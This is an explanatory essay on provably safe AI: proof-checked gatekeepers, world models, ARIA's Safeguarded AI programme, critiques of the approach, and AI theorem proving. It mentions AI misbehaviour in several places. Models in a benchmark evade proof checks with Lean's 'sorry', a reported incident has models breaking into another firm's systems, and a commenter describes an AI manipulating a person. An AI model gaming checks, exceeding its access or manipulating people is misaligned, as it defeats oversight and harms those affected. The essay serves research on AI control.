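# Provably Safe AI: Goldhaber and Omohundro's worldview and project list

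## What Goldhaber and Omohundro argue, and where the argument came from

Provably safe AI is a proposal for reducing the risks of artificial intelligence through mathematical proof. Its supporters want critical software, machines and institutions to come with a proof that they follow stated rules, so that even a hostile and very capable AI could not make them break those rules. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, proposed the idea in September 2023. In May 2024 a larger group, including both of them and Ben Goldhaber, described a broader family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI. Goldhaber and Omohundro discussed the strategy's future that July, and their summary appeared in August on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk.

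In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro argue that AI will soon prove theorems and write verified software quickly and cheaply. They say society should prepare to use that ability to replace vulnerable software, hardware and institutions. They finish with a list of fourteen projects.

### Specifications, proofs and proof checkers

The underlying technique dates back to at least 1949, when Alan Turing showed how to prove a program correct. A formal specification states in a precise logical language what a system must or must not do. Take a program that receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns *a* if it is at least as large as *b*, and *b* otherwise. Its specification has three clauses about the result *r*: *r* ≥ *a*, *r* ≥ *b*, and *r* equals either *a* or *b*. Without the last clause, which is easy to forget, a program that always returned the largest number the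 machine can store would meet the specification.

Testing cannot cover every input. If *a* and *b* are 64-bit numbers, there are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A proof needs two cases. If *a* ≥ *b*, the program returns *a*, which is at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them. If *b* > *a*, it returns *b*, and the same reasoning applies. Formal verification means using mathematical proofs like this one to show that a system, as modelled, satisfies its formal specification. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates much of the work. For harder programs, the user has to supply hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats.

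A proof checker is a small, simple program that confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. The check is mechanical and works the same way whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, and note that the checker runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

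Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of two symbols, a blind search for a proof 200 symbols long faces 2^200 strings, about 10^60. Splitting the goal into two independent parts of 100 symbols each cuts the number to about 2.5 × 10^30. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expected language models, which can suggest sensible subgoals, to speed up the search a great deal. Because checking a proof takes so little compute, the AI that searches for it need not be trustworthy, but people still have to trust the checker, the machine it runs on, the specification and the model of the system.

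### The 2023 paper

Tegmark and Omohundro ask researchers to adopt a "security mindset", the habit of designing against an intelligent opponent. Here the opponent is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, acting on its own or for a malicious person. They think training models towards human preferences is valuable but inadequate for this purpose, because people can alter an openly released model as they like. They argue that safety has to be built into both the AI and the computers, laboratories and weapons it could use to do harm.

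The design relies mainly on two components. Proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Provably compliant hardware checks for compliance before it acts, under rules that the authors call a provable contract. A graphics processor of this kind would not run any program without the required proof.

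The path to safety then has three steps. First, people use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge. Second, they use AI to turn the results into proof-carrying code. Third, the industry adopts a worldwide standard under which hardware and operating systems run only code that carries a proof that it meets the specifications, which are stricter where the risk is greater. The standard applies first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the processors that run AGI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. In the paper's bioterrorism example, the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine and the drone would each block a group that wanted to design and spread a virus.

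Goldhaber and Omohundro acknowledge that the middle step is controversial. They expect that the powerful systems people finally deploy will mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They argue that neural networks' strength is learning. Training can improve a network a little at a time by following a gradient, while a search through all possible programs has no gradient to follow. Once the network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code should be able to run it just as well. A language model might write that code directly, or researchers might extract it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

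Goldhaber and Omohundro admit that an AI that can turn all its own knowledge into code may already have to be an AGI, and that by then it may be too late. Training raises a similar problem, because training a network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it, on the kind of hardware the standard would restrict. The standard would need either an exception for training or a proof that nothing harmful can get out of a training run.

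### Is proof the only path?

In their paper's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". Their argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem: any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states, so they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way and, if it is malicious, will use it.

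The claim that a true safety property has a proof is correct for a fully described finite machine, and Gödel's results aren't needed to show it. One can list every state the machine can reach by starting from its initial states and following every possible input until no new states appear. If no state on the list is unsafe, the list is a proof of safety. Otherwise, the path to an unsafe state is an attack.

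The list of states can be too long to write down or check. A machine with 1,000 bits (125 bytes) of memory has 2^1000 states, or about 10^301, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A much shorter proof may exist, as it did for the program above, where two cases replaced 10^38 tests. But the theorem puts no limit on proof length, and there is good reason to think that some true safety properties have no short proof. Deciding whether a compactly described machine can ever reach an unsafe state is a PSPACE-complete problem. If there were a short proof for every machine that cannot reach one, then NP and PSPACE, two classes of problem that most complexity theorists believe are different, would be the same.

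The absence of a proof implies a flaw only if no proof of any length exists. In practice, engineers know only that nobody has found a proof, which doesn't establish whether a flaw exists. Even if one does, an attacker has to search the same enormous space and may never find it.

A proof also covers only what the description of the machine includes. Suppose someone proves that a program never prints a password. If the description leaves out running time, the proof holds even when an attacker can work out the password by timing the program's answers.

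Goldhaber and Omohundro concede that infrastructure could in theory be safe without anyone writing out the proofs. They then base their case for "only" on confidence. Without proofs, people would have to rely on beliefs and evidence, and a clever adversary can manipulate both. That is a real advantage of proof, but as an argument for a single path it is close to true by definition, because only proof can give the certainty of proof. It does not establish that every weaker form of assurance would fail to keep an AGI under control.

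Omohundro has since put the point more carefully, writing in answer to critics that formal verification does not suddenly make safety and security easy. He claims that a complex system without a formal proof of its safety properties is very likely to be unsafe, because complex systems are hardly ever safe by accident. This version of the argument generalises from experience and does not need Gödel. Decades of security holes in ordinary software support it, but it leaves open how much engineers will manage to prove.

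### The worldview of 2024

Goldhaber and Omohundro start from *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner thought human-level AI was likely by 2027 and superhuman AI likely in 2028 or 2029. Goldhaber and Omohundro's argument assumes much less. They say humanity must begin to prepare immediately if the chance of "transformative" AI by 2030 is above 10%, where "transformative" means changing society as much as the industrial revolution did.

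Goldhaber and Omohundro next argue that the systems needing protection are already weak. Power grids, telephone networks and internet services are full of flaws, and present security barely holds off human attackers. Powerful AI for cyberattacks would give attackers the advantage, but the same progress in AI also offers a defence. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years. AI has since passed that level. They combine this ability with autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary language, mathematics or code into a formal language. An organisation could then feed in its existing documents and code and get back verified replacements. They expect hardware to take much longer, and they want to extend the method to money, contracts, voting and government.

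They reject two other responses as unstable. If the United States paused frontier AI development, China or another country could gain by speeding up. Limits on open models would fail because any group can put a model's weights on BitTorrent. That leaves a world in which both attackers and defenders have strong AI.

Goldhaber and Omohundro think societies will not secure such a world in advance, because societies tend to act on a threat only after it has done harm. Once an AI-powered attack has brought down a power grid or a financial system, they expect demand for secure infrastructure to be huge, and whoever has a plan ready can shape the response. Goldhaber and Omohundro therefore advise preparing for future tools rather than putting large efforts into building with present ones. A team might spend a year in 2024 building an AI system to control an industrial process safely, when two years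 later a tool might produce a formally verified version in an afternoon from a specification of the requirements.

The advice makes sense for specifications, because a precise account of what a chemical plant's controller must never do stays useful whichever AI eventually writes the controller. The advice is weaker for anything people learn only by building. A team that waits for better tools will also find out later which of its specifications were wrong. Goldhaber and Omohundro partly allow for this by including small demonstration systems in their project list.

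One commenter on the post estimated that the effort would take at least a 5-to-10-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance, and so expected most of it to come too late on Aschenbrenner's timeline. Omohundro answered that AIs would do most of the work. The commenter accepted that but said that changing programmers' habits and replacing physical equipment would still be bottlenecks. Omohundro agreed that the human response was "the great unknown" and suspected that the big shifts would not come until AI had caused disasters.

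### The dispute over pausing

Another commenter objected to the rejection of a pause, arguing that a pause does not have to be stable to help. The commenter wrote that a pause would be worth something if it gained time, and that if only the United States stopped, fewer people would be working on dangerous AI.

Omohundro discussed pausing AI development in a reply to a commenter with experience in cryptography, who could not see how the agenda was an alternative to a pause. Omohundro said that a pause would be great if it were possible. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for one, and thought it had started a good discussion but had not slowed development. He argued that because a pause is unstable, it gives a little extra time at best, and that this time has lasting value only if people use it, ideally to work out the pieces of provable safety.

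That concedes most of the objection. Instability limits how much a pause can achieve but does not make it useless, and researchers who are short of time have more reason than most to want one. The two policies could even support each other, because one of the fourteen projects is hardware that would let governments verify compliance with a treaty restricting which AI models may run.

Opinion inside the industry has moved in the same direction. Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 467*, his newsletter on AI research, that in 2026 about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They made both halves of the earlier argument, that society may need "the option to buy time" and that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September the heads of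 Anthropic and OpenAI also called for a slowdown, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). These calls make the flat dismissal of 2024 look premature, though they don't show whether a pause would hold.

### Llama 4 and the warning shot

Two of the post's expectations had dates. In its "potential positive scenario", groups would fine-tune Llama 4, Meta's next openly released model, in 2025 to generate verified software and hardware. The fine-tuned model would spread widely, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". Meta did release Llama 4 in April 2025, but no verified-software model built on it is known to have spread as described. Software vulnerabilities remain, as the break-ins of the following year showed.

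The other expectation was a "warning shot". The post quoted a 29% chance of one before 20 October 2026 from Manifold, a play-money prediction platform. The market, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, defined a warning shot narrowly, as a single event that makes at least two of six named organisations (OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese institute BAAI) change direction sharply and put substantially more effort into alignment. The post used the figure to support a claim about demand for secure infrastructure, which the definition does not mention.

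The official resolution is unconfirmed, so we have to judge by the events themselves. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called a July 2026 incident, in which its own models broke into another firm's systems, a "warning shot" and announced stricter safeguards. That is a good candidate for one of the six, but a second is harder to find. Anthropic is not on the list. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed the statement on pacing, but that does not mean their employers changed course, so on a strict reading the condition was half met.

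Whether harm really creates demand for security matters more to the strategy, and an August 2026 essay in the newsletter Digital Spirits, *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, gives reason to doubt that it does. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used commercial AI models against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, and policymakers reacted very little. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group was using its model to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several hacking operations. Washington's biggest response was one congressional hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. The OpenAI incident, by contrast, quickly drew letters from the leaders of a House subcommittee and from fifteen state attorneys general. The essay attributes this reaction partly to the incident making a good story and partly to the laboratories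 themselves stressing its importance.

On this evidence, the scale of the damage does not reliably predict the scale of the response. The letters asked for a briefing and for data to be preserved, and nobody was asking for verified infrastructure. A plan prepared in advance may well be useful after a disaster, but the disaster may not create demand for it.

### The fourteen projects

The numbers below are those of the original list; the grouping is by what people would have to build.

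| Group | No. | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications and models | 1 | Better methods for writing formal specifications, with searchable databases of existing ones |
| | 6 | A demonstration that an adversary with stated abilities cannot push a system into a stated unsafe state |
| | 9 | A library of safety specifications that engineers can combine and reuse |
| | 10 | A development process for choosing, checking and updating world models and specifications |
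| | 12 | Digital twins: accurate simulations of computer systems and physical systems |
| Software and mathematics | 2 | Translation between formal languages, so that a Dafny programmer can use theorems from Lean |
| | 3 | A formal library of statistical and machine-learning methods, with provable bounds on their behaviour |
| | 5 | Formal models of security and cryptography, for verifying designs and rebuilding flawed ones |
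| Physical devices and institutions | 4 | Precise specifications for physical systems, grounding each engineering discipline in physics |
| | 7 | A formal model of mechanical engineering |
| | 8 | A mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it |
| | 11 | Provable hardware, such as tamper-evident sensors and secure memory |
| | 13 | Small demonstration networks, such as a provably secure camera system |
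| | 14 | Industry standards for verification, and policy for treaties that hardware enforces |

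## Specifying safety and checking an AI's proposed actions

Proving a system safe requires first specifying what counts as safe and how the world around the system behaves. Five of the fourteen projects deal with these specifications. Such specifications matter most in a design built around a gatekeeper, a trusted component that allows an AI's proposed action only if the accompanying safety proof passes verification.

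### How a gatekeeper works

People first write a safety specification and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The AI then proposes an action with a proof that, according to the world model, the action cannot break the specification. The gatekeeper runs a proof checker, so nobody has to trust the AI. If every step of the proof holds, the gatekeeper passes the action to the machinery. If a step fails or the AI offers no proof, the gatekeeper blocks the action and a simpler, trusted controller takes over. This works only if the AI has no other way to reach the machinery.

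As an invented example, suppose a heater must stay at or below 50 degrees. Its thermometer reads 46 and may be off by up to 0.5 degrees. The world model allows for a disturbance, such as sunlight, that adds up to 1 degree before the next reading. If the AI plans to add 2 degrees, the worst case is 46 + 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 49.5, so a proof exists that the heater will stay within its limit, and the gatekeeper accepts the plan. If the AI plans to add 3 degrees, the heater could reach 50.5, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan, even though the heater would ordinarily end up near 49.

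If sunlight can actually add 2 degrees, the accepted plan can reach 50.5, even though its proof was valid and a checker would accept it again. This is the world-specification gap, the difference between what people specified or modelled and what matters in reality, and no proof about the model can close it.

A second problem arises even when the model is right. The accepted plan may leave the heater at 49.5 degrees. If the trusted controller can only switch the heating off, one more degree from sunlight takes the temperature to 50.5. Checking one step at a time is therefore not enough, and the gatekeeper should accept a plan only if it leaves the heater in a state from which the trusted controller can keep it safe, for instance with a fan that removes heat as fast as the worst disturbance adds it.

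### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general framework behind such checks. The framework has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which supplies a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model makes guarantees about consequences possible. Without one, a verifier could establish that a chatbot's answer contains no banned word, but not that the answer causes no harm.

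The strictest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification. A weaker one limits the probability. For every model *M* that the engineers consider, it states that

P_M(violation) ≤ ε.

Suppose the heater's disturbance exceeds 1 degree in at most one interval in 1,000. Then the plan to add 2 degrees has at most a 0.1% chance of taking the heater past 50. The framework also allows estimates that would approach a correct bound given unlimited computing time. It is much less accurate to call these "guaranteed", because the estimate may be too low at any given moment.

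Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data gets a 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited get a 3, and models with a proof that they follow soundly from the laws of physics get a 4. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. They grade specifications on a similar scale, from no specification to a complete account of everything humans might want.

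People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and readable, and point out that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing the actions a person might take, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for each one.

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to turn an AI's knowledge into proof-carrying code, but the wider framework lets a neural network that nobody understands propose actions, as long as the verifier can check them. It also lets engineers learn the world model from data and accept a probability of safety rather than certainty.

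Omohundro defended a strict version of the gatekeeper. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, he wrote that an AI that cannot prove its program or control policy safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter thought this rule would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it covered every potentially dangerous use. A company that waits for proofs would lose business to one that does not, so a law or an industry standard would probably have to require the strict version.

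### The Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", set out to build a gatekeeper at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. ARIA put £59 million behind his programme, Safeguarded AI. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has since succeeded him as programme director, and he remains as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, which would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

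The plan had separate parts for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes an £18 million award to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. Other teams would then use the resulting "gatekeeper AI" in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without a dedicated team.

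ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, which were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that the plan rested on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that progress had proved this hypothesis false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

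This seriously weakens the gatekeeper as a general answer to dangerous AI, because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI that somebody puts behind it. Goldhaber and Omohundro had used the spread of open models to argue against restricting them, but that spread also counts against gatekeepers, unless hardware is built so that it cannot run an AI without one.

In late 2026 the programme is mainly building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. It is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects and inviting more teams to build software components in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results. Ammann still lists physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup among possible later applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

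### Specifications, adversaries and models

The databases of Project 1 in *Provably Safe AI* would let engineers search existing specifications by meaning. With Project 9's library they could also combine specifications, which is difficult because one device can violate another's assumptions. The heater's proof, for example, assumes that its surroundings add at most 1 degree. If a pump is installed beside it and the pump's specification allows it to add 2 degrees, the two devices together can break the 50-degree limit even though each meets its own specification. Every entry in the library therefore has to state its assumptions, and a tool has to compare them.

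Project 9 also includes finding ways to tell whether a specification is complete, but nobody has a finished list of human requirements to compare it with. The 50-degree specification, for example, is incomplete because a heater that never heats would meet it.

For Project 6, the demonstration against a stated adversary, engineers would define the strategies available to the adversary and prove that none of them leads to an unsafe state. The heater calculation already has this form. It holds against an attacker who can add up to 1 degree and falsify the thermometer reading by up to 0.5 degrees, because it assumes the worst case for both. The 0.1% bound does not protect against an attacker, because even if sunlight rarely adds more than 1 degree, someone with a heat gun can do so at any time.

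Omohundro makes the same distinction between chance and malice. He notes that mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but an adversary who can tamper with the beams' manufacture can make those models false. The formal model then has to include the weak points in its own assumptions. He therefore asks for proofs against a specified class of adversaries, and a stronger class requires the model to cover more of the world.

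As part of the development process in Project 10, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest prizes for supplying the pieces of a system. A prize for overheating the heater might reveal the 2-degree disturbance. The engineers would then widen the model, and the most heat the gatekeeper could allow at a reading of 46 would fall from 2.5 degrees to 1.5. They would also have to recheck every earlier proof. Even the first model takes a lot of work. One of ARIA's teams interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain while building its models of the field.

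Goldhaber and Omohundro want to use Project 12's simulations, called digital twins, for cybersecurity, AI evaluations and even buildings whose specifications reflect a wide range of human preferences. A twin can find failures with little effort, but even an accurate simulation may not be a safe basis for proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The developers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot beats most people. Nobody has a certified limit on how far the springs differ from the rubber, so a proof about the simulated bat would not carry over to the real one.

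### Can anyone model the threats that matter?

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published an essay that Ammann considers one of the two most substantive critiques of the approach. His first objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. They showed that the program would run as designed, but a short circuit could still have ruined the landing. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

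Dickson also argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. He thinks predicting what a new virus would do to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

His third limitation is missing data, since even a perfect model needs an accurate description of the starting state. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, and at that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes.

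In a January 2025 reply, Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model but denies that the model has to be exact. It has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes every behaviour of the real system and may include others. The heater's proof, for example, needs only a thermometer that is accurate to within half a degree. Her reply answers the objection about missing data well wherever a rough measurement narrows down the outcomes enough.

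Overapproximation is a much weaker answer to the objection about complexity. Anyone can overapproximate a new virus by saying it will infect between zero people and everyone on Earth. This model covers every possibility, but it is useless because a gatekeeper relying on it would reject every virus. Ammann expects AI to help people build tighter models of complicated systems, but nobody has yet shown a sound and useful bound on an unknown virus's effects on the human body.

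In a more ambitious reply, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But the defender's model has to cover every path, while an attacker needs to understand only one that works and can try again after a failure.

Soundness is a claim about the world, and no one can prove that sunlight never adds more than 1 degree. Ammann's second line of defence is a runtime monitor, which switches to a more cautious controller if events fall outside what the model allows. Suppose the thermometer reads 40 and the heating is off. The next reading should be at most 42, allowing 1 degree for the disturbance and 0.5 for the error in each reading. A reading of 42.4 shows that the model is wrong while the heater is still far from the 50-degree limit. But if the thermometer reads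 46 and the plan is to add 2 degrees, the first warning may come after the heater has passed the limit. Monitoring is good at catching errors that appear early, so an attacker has a strong reason to wait until the margin is small.

Ammann also defends guarantees that cover only a short time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof of safety for *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε = 0.001, that bound is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A gatekeeper can therefore authorise a short period and require a new proof before the next one. Ammann describes a design in which the AI has to prove only that a trusted backup could still recover from whatever the AI does next, as the fan can with the heater. This design suits heaters, aircraft and power grids, but not irreversible actions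 such as releasing a pathogen.

### The DNA synthesizer

A DNA synthesizer makes strands of DNA to order. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro gave synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens as one example of what their hardware could do. Dickson took this as a promise to predict which sequences would harm human bodies. Omohundro replied that he had meant something much simpler, a machine that checks each requested sequence against an approved list. Dickson's reading better fits the 2024 paper, in which Dalrymple and colleagues propose to prove that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

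A list of approved sequences also differs from a list of forbidden pathogens, which is the more natural reading of the 2023 wording.

| Specification | What a proof would guarantee | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | It accepts no unlisted sequence, whoever asks for it | Mistakes in the list, and dangerous combinations of approved pieces |
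| The machine makes no sequence on a list of pathogens | It refuses every listed sequence | New pathogens, and altered versions missing from the list |
| The machine makes no sequence that would harm people | It refuses harmful sequences, including new ones, if the model of biology is right | Every error in the model of biology |

Checking a sequence against an approved list requires no biology, because the program only compares strings of letters. Engineers could specify and verify that program with existing methods, so Dickson's objection about complexity does not apply to it. The hard question of what goes on the list is left to people.

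Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated", set the exercise of writing a world model and a specification that would block unsafe outcomes in a biology laboratory without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on gene drives. An approved list would make a scientist like Esvelt wait for permission each time he designed something new. The delay may be worth it for a machine that can make pathogens, but the proof does not help the reviewers decide whether to give permission.

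### When the definition of safety is wrong

Quoting their own earlier essay, "Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?", a commenter on *Provably Safe AI* with experience in cryptography feared that researchers would prove a design safe and then discover that the proof was wrong or had formalised the wrong notion of safety. Both mistakes happen often in cryptography, the commenter wrote, even after decades of work on what "secure" should mean.

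A proof checker deals with most of the first problem but does nothing about the second. Cryptographers had an easier task than AI safety researchers because secrecy is a much narrower idea than harm. The commenter gave the example of an AI that uses a persuasive but false argument to talk a person out of their goals, which no lock or password would prevent. To state formally that the person is still "secure", somebody would have to define what it means to subvert a mind.

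Omohundro replied that society should not try to settle all such philosophical questions now. He would start by formalising mechanisms such as voting and prediction markets, so that people could be confident the infrastructure implements them. That is a reasonable place to start, though a correctly implemented vote does not protect voters whom an AI has deceived.

Hatfield-Dodds had declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He supports the research as part of a varied portfolio, but he found the paper uncritical about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. In his view, none of the proposed approaches guarantees safety, because safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it. He expected the difficulty of defining the world model and the specification to be fatal in practice, and preferred to combine proofs with testing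 and experiments.

A co-author replied that the paper allows other routes, such as extracting readable policies from a neural network. This only partly answers the objection, because the alternative still aims for a verifiable guarantee, while Hatfield-Dodds was defending evidence that falls short of a guarantee.

### Proof as one layer of defence

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (Quinn Dougherty, 2025) takes a position close to that of Hatfield-Dodds, but from inside formal methods. Dougherty values proof because it confines the remaining faults to the world-specification gap and to side channels, such as a program's running time. Dougherty would rely on other layers of defence to deal with those faults. One commenter on the 2024 post had called Guaranteed Safe AI a largely "swiss cheesey worldview", referring to stacked slices of cheese whose holes do not line up.

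Omohundro wants to close the gap. For the most secure infrastructure, he would prove security against any agent that obeys the laws of physics, however intelligent. Dalrymple and colleagues call world models at the level of physics very ambitious and expect them to be immensely difficult to compute. Some of the people most worried about AI think no proof could go that far. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers "No", because any proof about an AI's behaviour in the real world can fail if people are wrong about how the world works.

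The layered view is weak because it depends on the layers failing independently. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But an intelligent attacker will look for a single cause that defeats both. The heater's fan is a second layer, but the engineers chose its size using the same model that the gatekeeper uses. When the sun adds 2 degrees, the gatekeeper accepts a plan it should reject, and the fan is too weak to compensate.

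## Proving software correct with AI

Software is better suited to proof than physical systems such as heaters or viruses. A program's code already describes what the computer should do, so a proof needs only an exact account of the programming language or the processor, not a model of physical conditions such as sunlight.

### From specification to checked proof

A program can find the largest number in a list by storing the first number as *m*, then going through the rest and replacing *m* whenever a later number is larger. Its specification is that the final *m* is at least as large as every number in the list and equal to one of them.

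The list can have any length, so two cases are no longer enough. The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that after the program has looked at *i* numbers, *m* is at least as large as each of them and equal to one of them. This holds at the start, when *i* is 1. If it holds for *i* numbers, it also holds for *i* + 1, because the program replaces *m* with the next number exactly when that number is larger. At the end *i* equals the length of the list, so the invariant is the same statement as the specification.

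Dafny translates the code, specification and invariant into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which searches for a case that breaks them. If the solver proves that no such case exists, Dafny accepts the program. In Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, a person or an AI writes the proof as a series of commands called tactics, such as "use induction on the length of the list". Lean expands them into a complete proof, and a small proof checker verifies it.

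Dafny takes less work when the solver succeeds. Dougherty notes that when the solver runs on without an answer, the user learns little about what went wrong. Dafny also normally produces no complete proof that a small checker could verify, so people have to trust the solver, a far larger program. The two styles are growing closer. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes a new tactic, modelled on such solvers, for proving the thousands of routine conditions that a large program generates.

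Splitting a long proof into parts shortens the search only if the intermediate statements are true. A tester quoted in The Context's *Opus 4.8 One-Shots an Algorithm With Its Proof* (2026) found that earlier models wasted time trying to prove doubtful intermediate statements, while Claude Opus 4.8 switched to another strategy.

### The forecast of PhD-level proving

In August 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years. A year later, AI was good at some kinds of program proof and poor at others. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-authored, gave language models formal specifications and asked for both the program and the proof. One task was to add two binary numbers, and its specification required a list of zeros and ones whose value equals the sum of the inputs. Models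 usually had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the Rust language), and 27% in Lean. About 4,000 of the roughly 6,400 Lean tasks came from a collection that the researchers did not use for the other two languages, so the differences in success rate are not due to the languages alone.

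In an easier exercise, people supply the program and the AI only fills in the hints. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such programs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that the 96% combines the successes of several models, and that the best single model reached about 89%. Tegmark quoted the 96% figure in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*.

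These experiments also showed a limit to the idea that nobody has to trust the AI. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a language model's hallucinations do not matter, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. That is right about the steps of a proof, but a model can also skip them. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and Bursuc and colleagues had to scan the answers for this and other tricks. They also found a handful of specifications so incomplete that a trivial program met them.

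Newer tests are harder. *Vero* (2026) requires AI agents to produce whole verified software repositories. A task counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because easy specifications can inflate a partial score.

The evidence on the forecast is clearest in mathematics. In early August 2026, almost exactly two years after the post, a small team at Anthropic started its model Claude on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude finished in eleven days, and the final theorem rests on 29,511 smaller ones, according to Anthropic. People commented on priorities but wrote none of the mathematics. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so this was more autoformalization than discovery. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had found it with Claude, according to Understanding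 AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, 17 million lines of Lean, the next day after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Few human PhDs ever do comparable work, so the forecast was, if anything, too cautious.

Dickson's fourth limitation was that AI would provide major help only once it was superintelligent, if at all, which would be too late. He granted that AI would probably be good at proving, but he thought the hard part was modelling and specification. Human experts had already spent millions of hours on that work, and he doubted that many more expert-level minds would change much.

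Dickson was too pessimistic about software. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarizes research, describes a 2026 test in which Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a set of Lean programming tasks. Dickson also underestimated how fast AI could work. According to Anthropic, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a multi-year community effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, and Claude did it in eleven days. Claude could work that fast because Lean checks each step immediately. No checker can do that for a model of a virus in a human body, which has to be tested by experiment, so Dickson's limitation still holds for physical threats.

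### Proofs for 123 libraries

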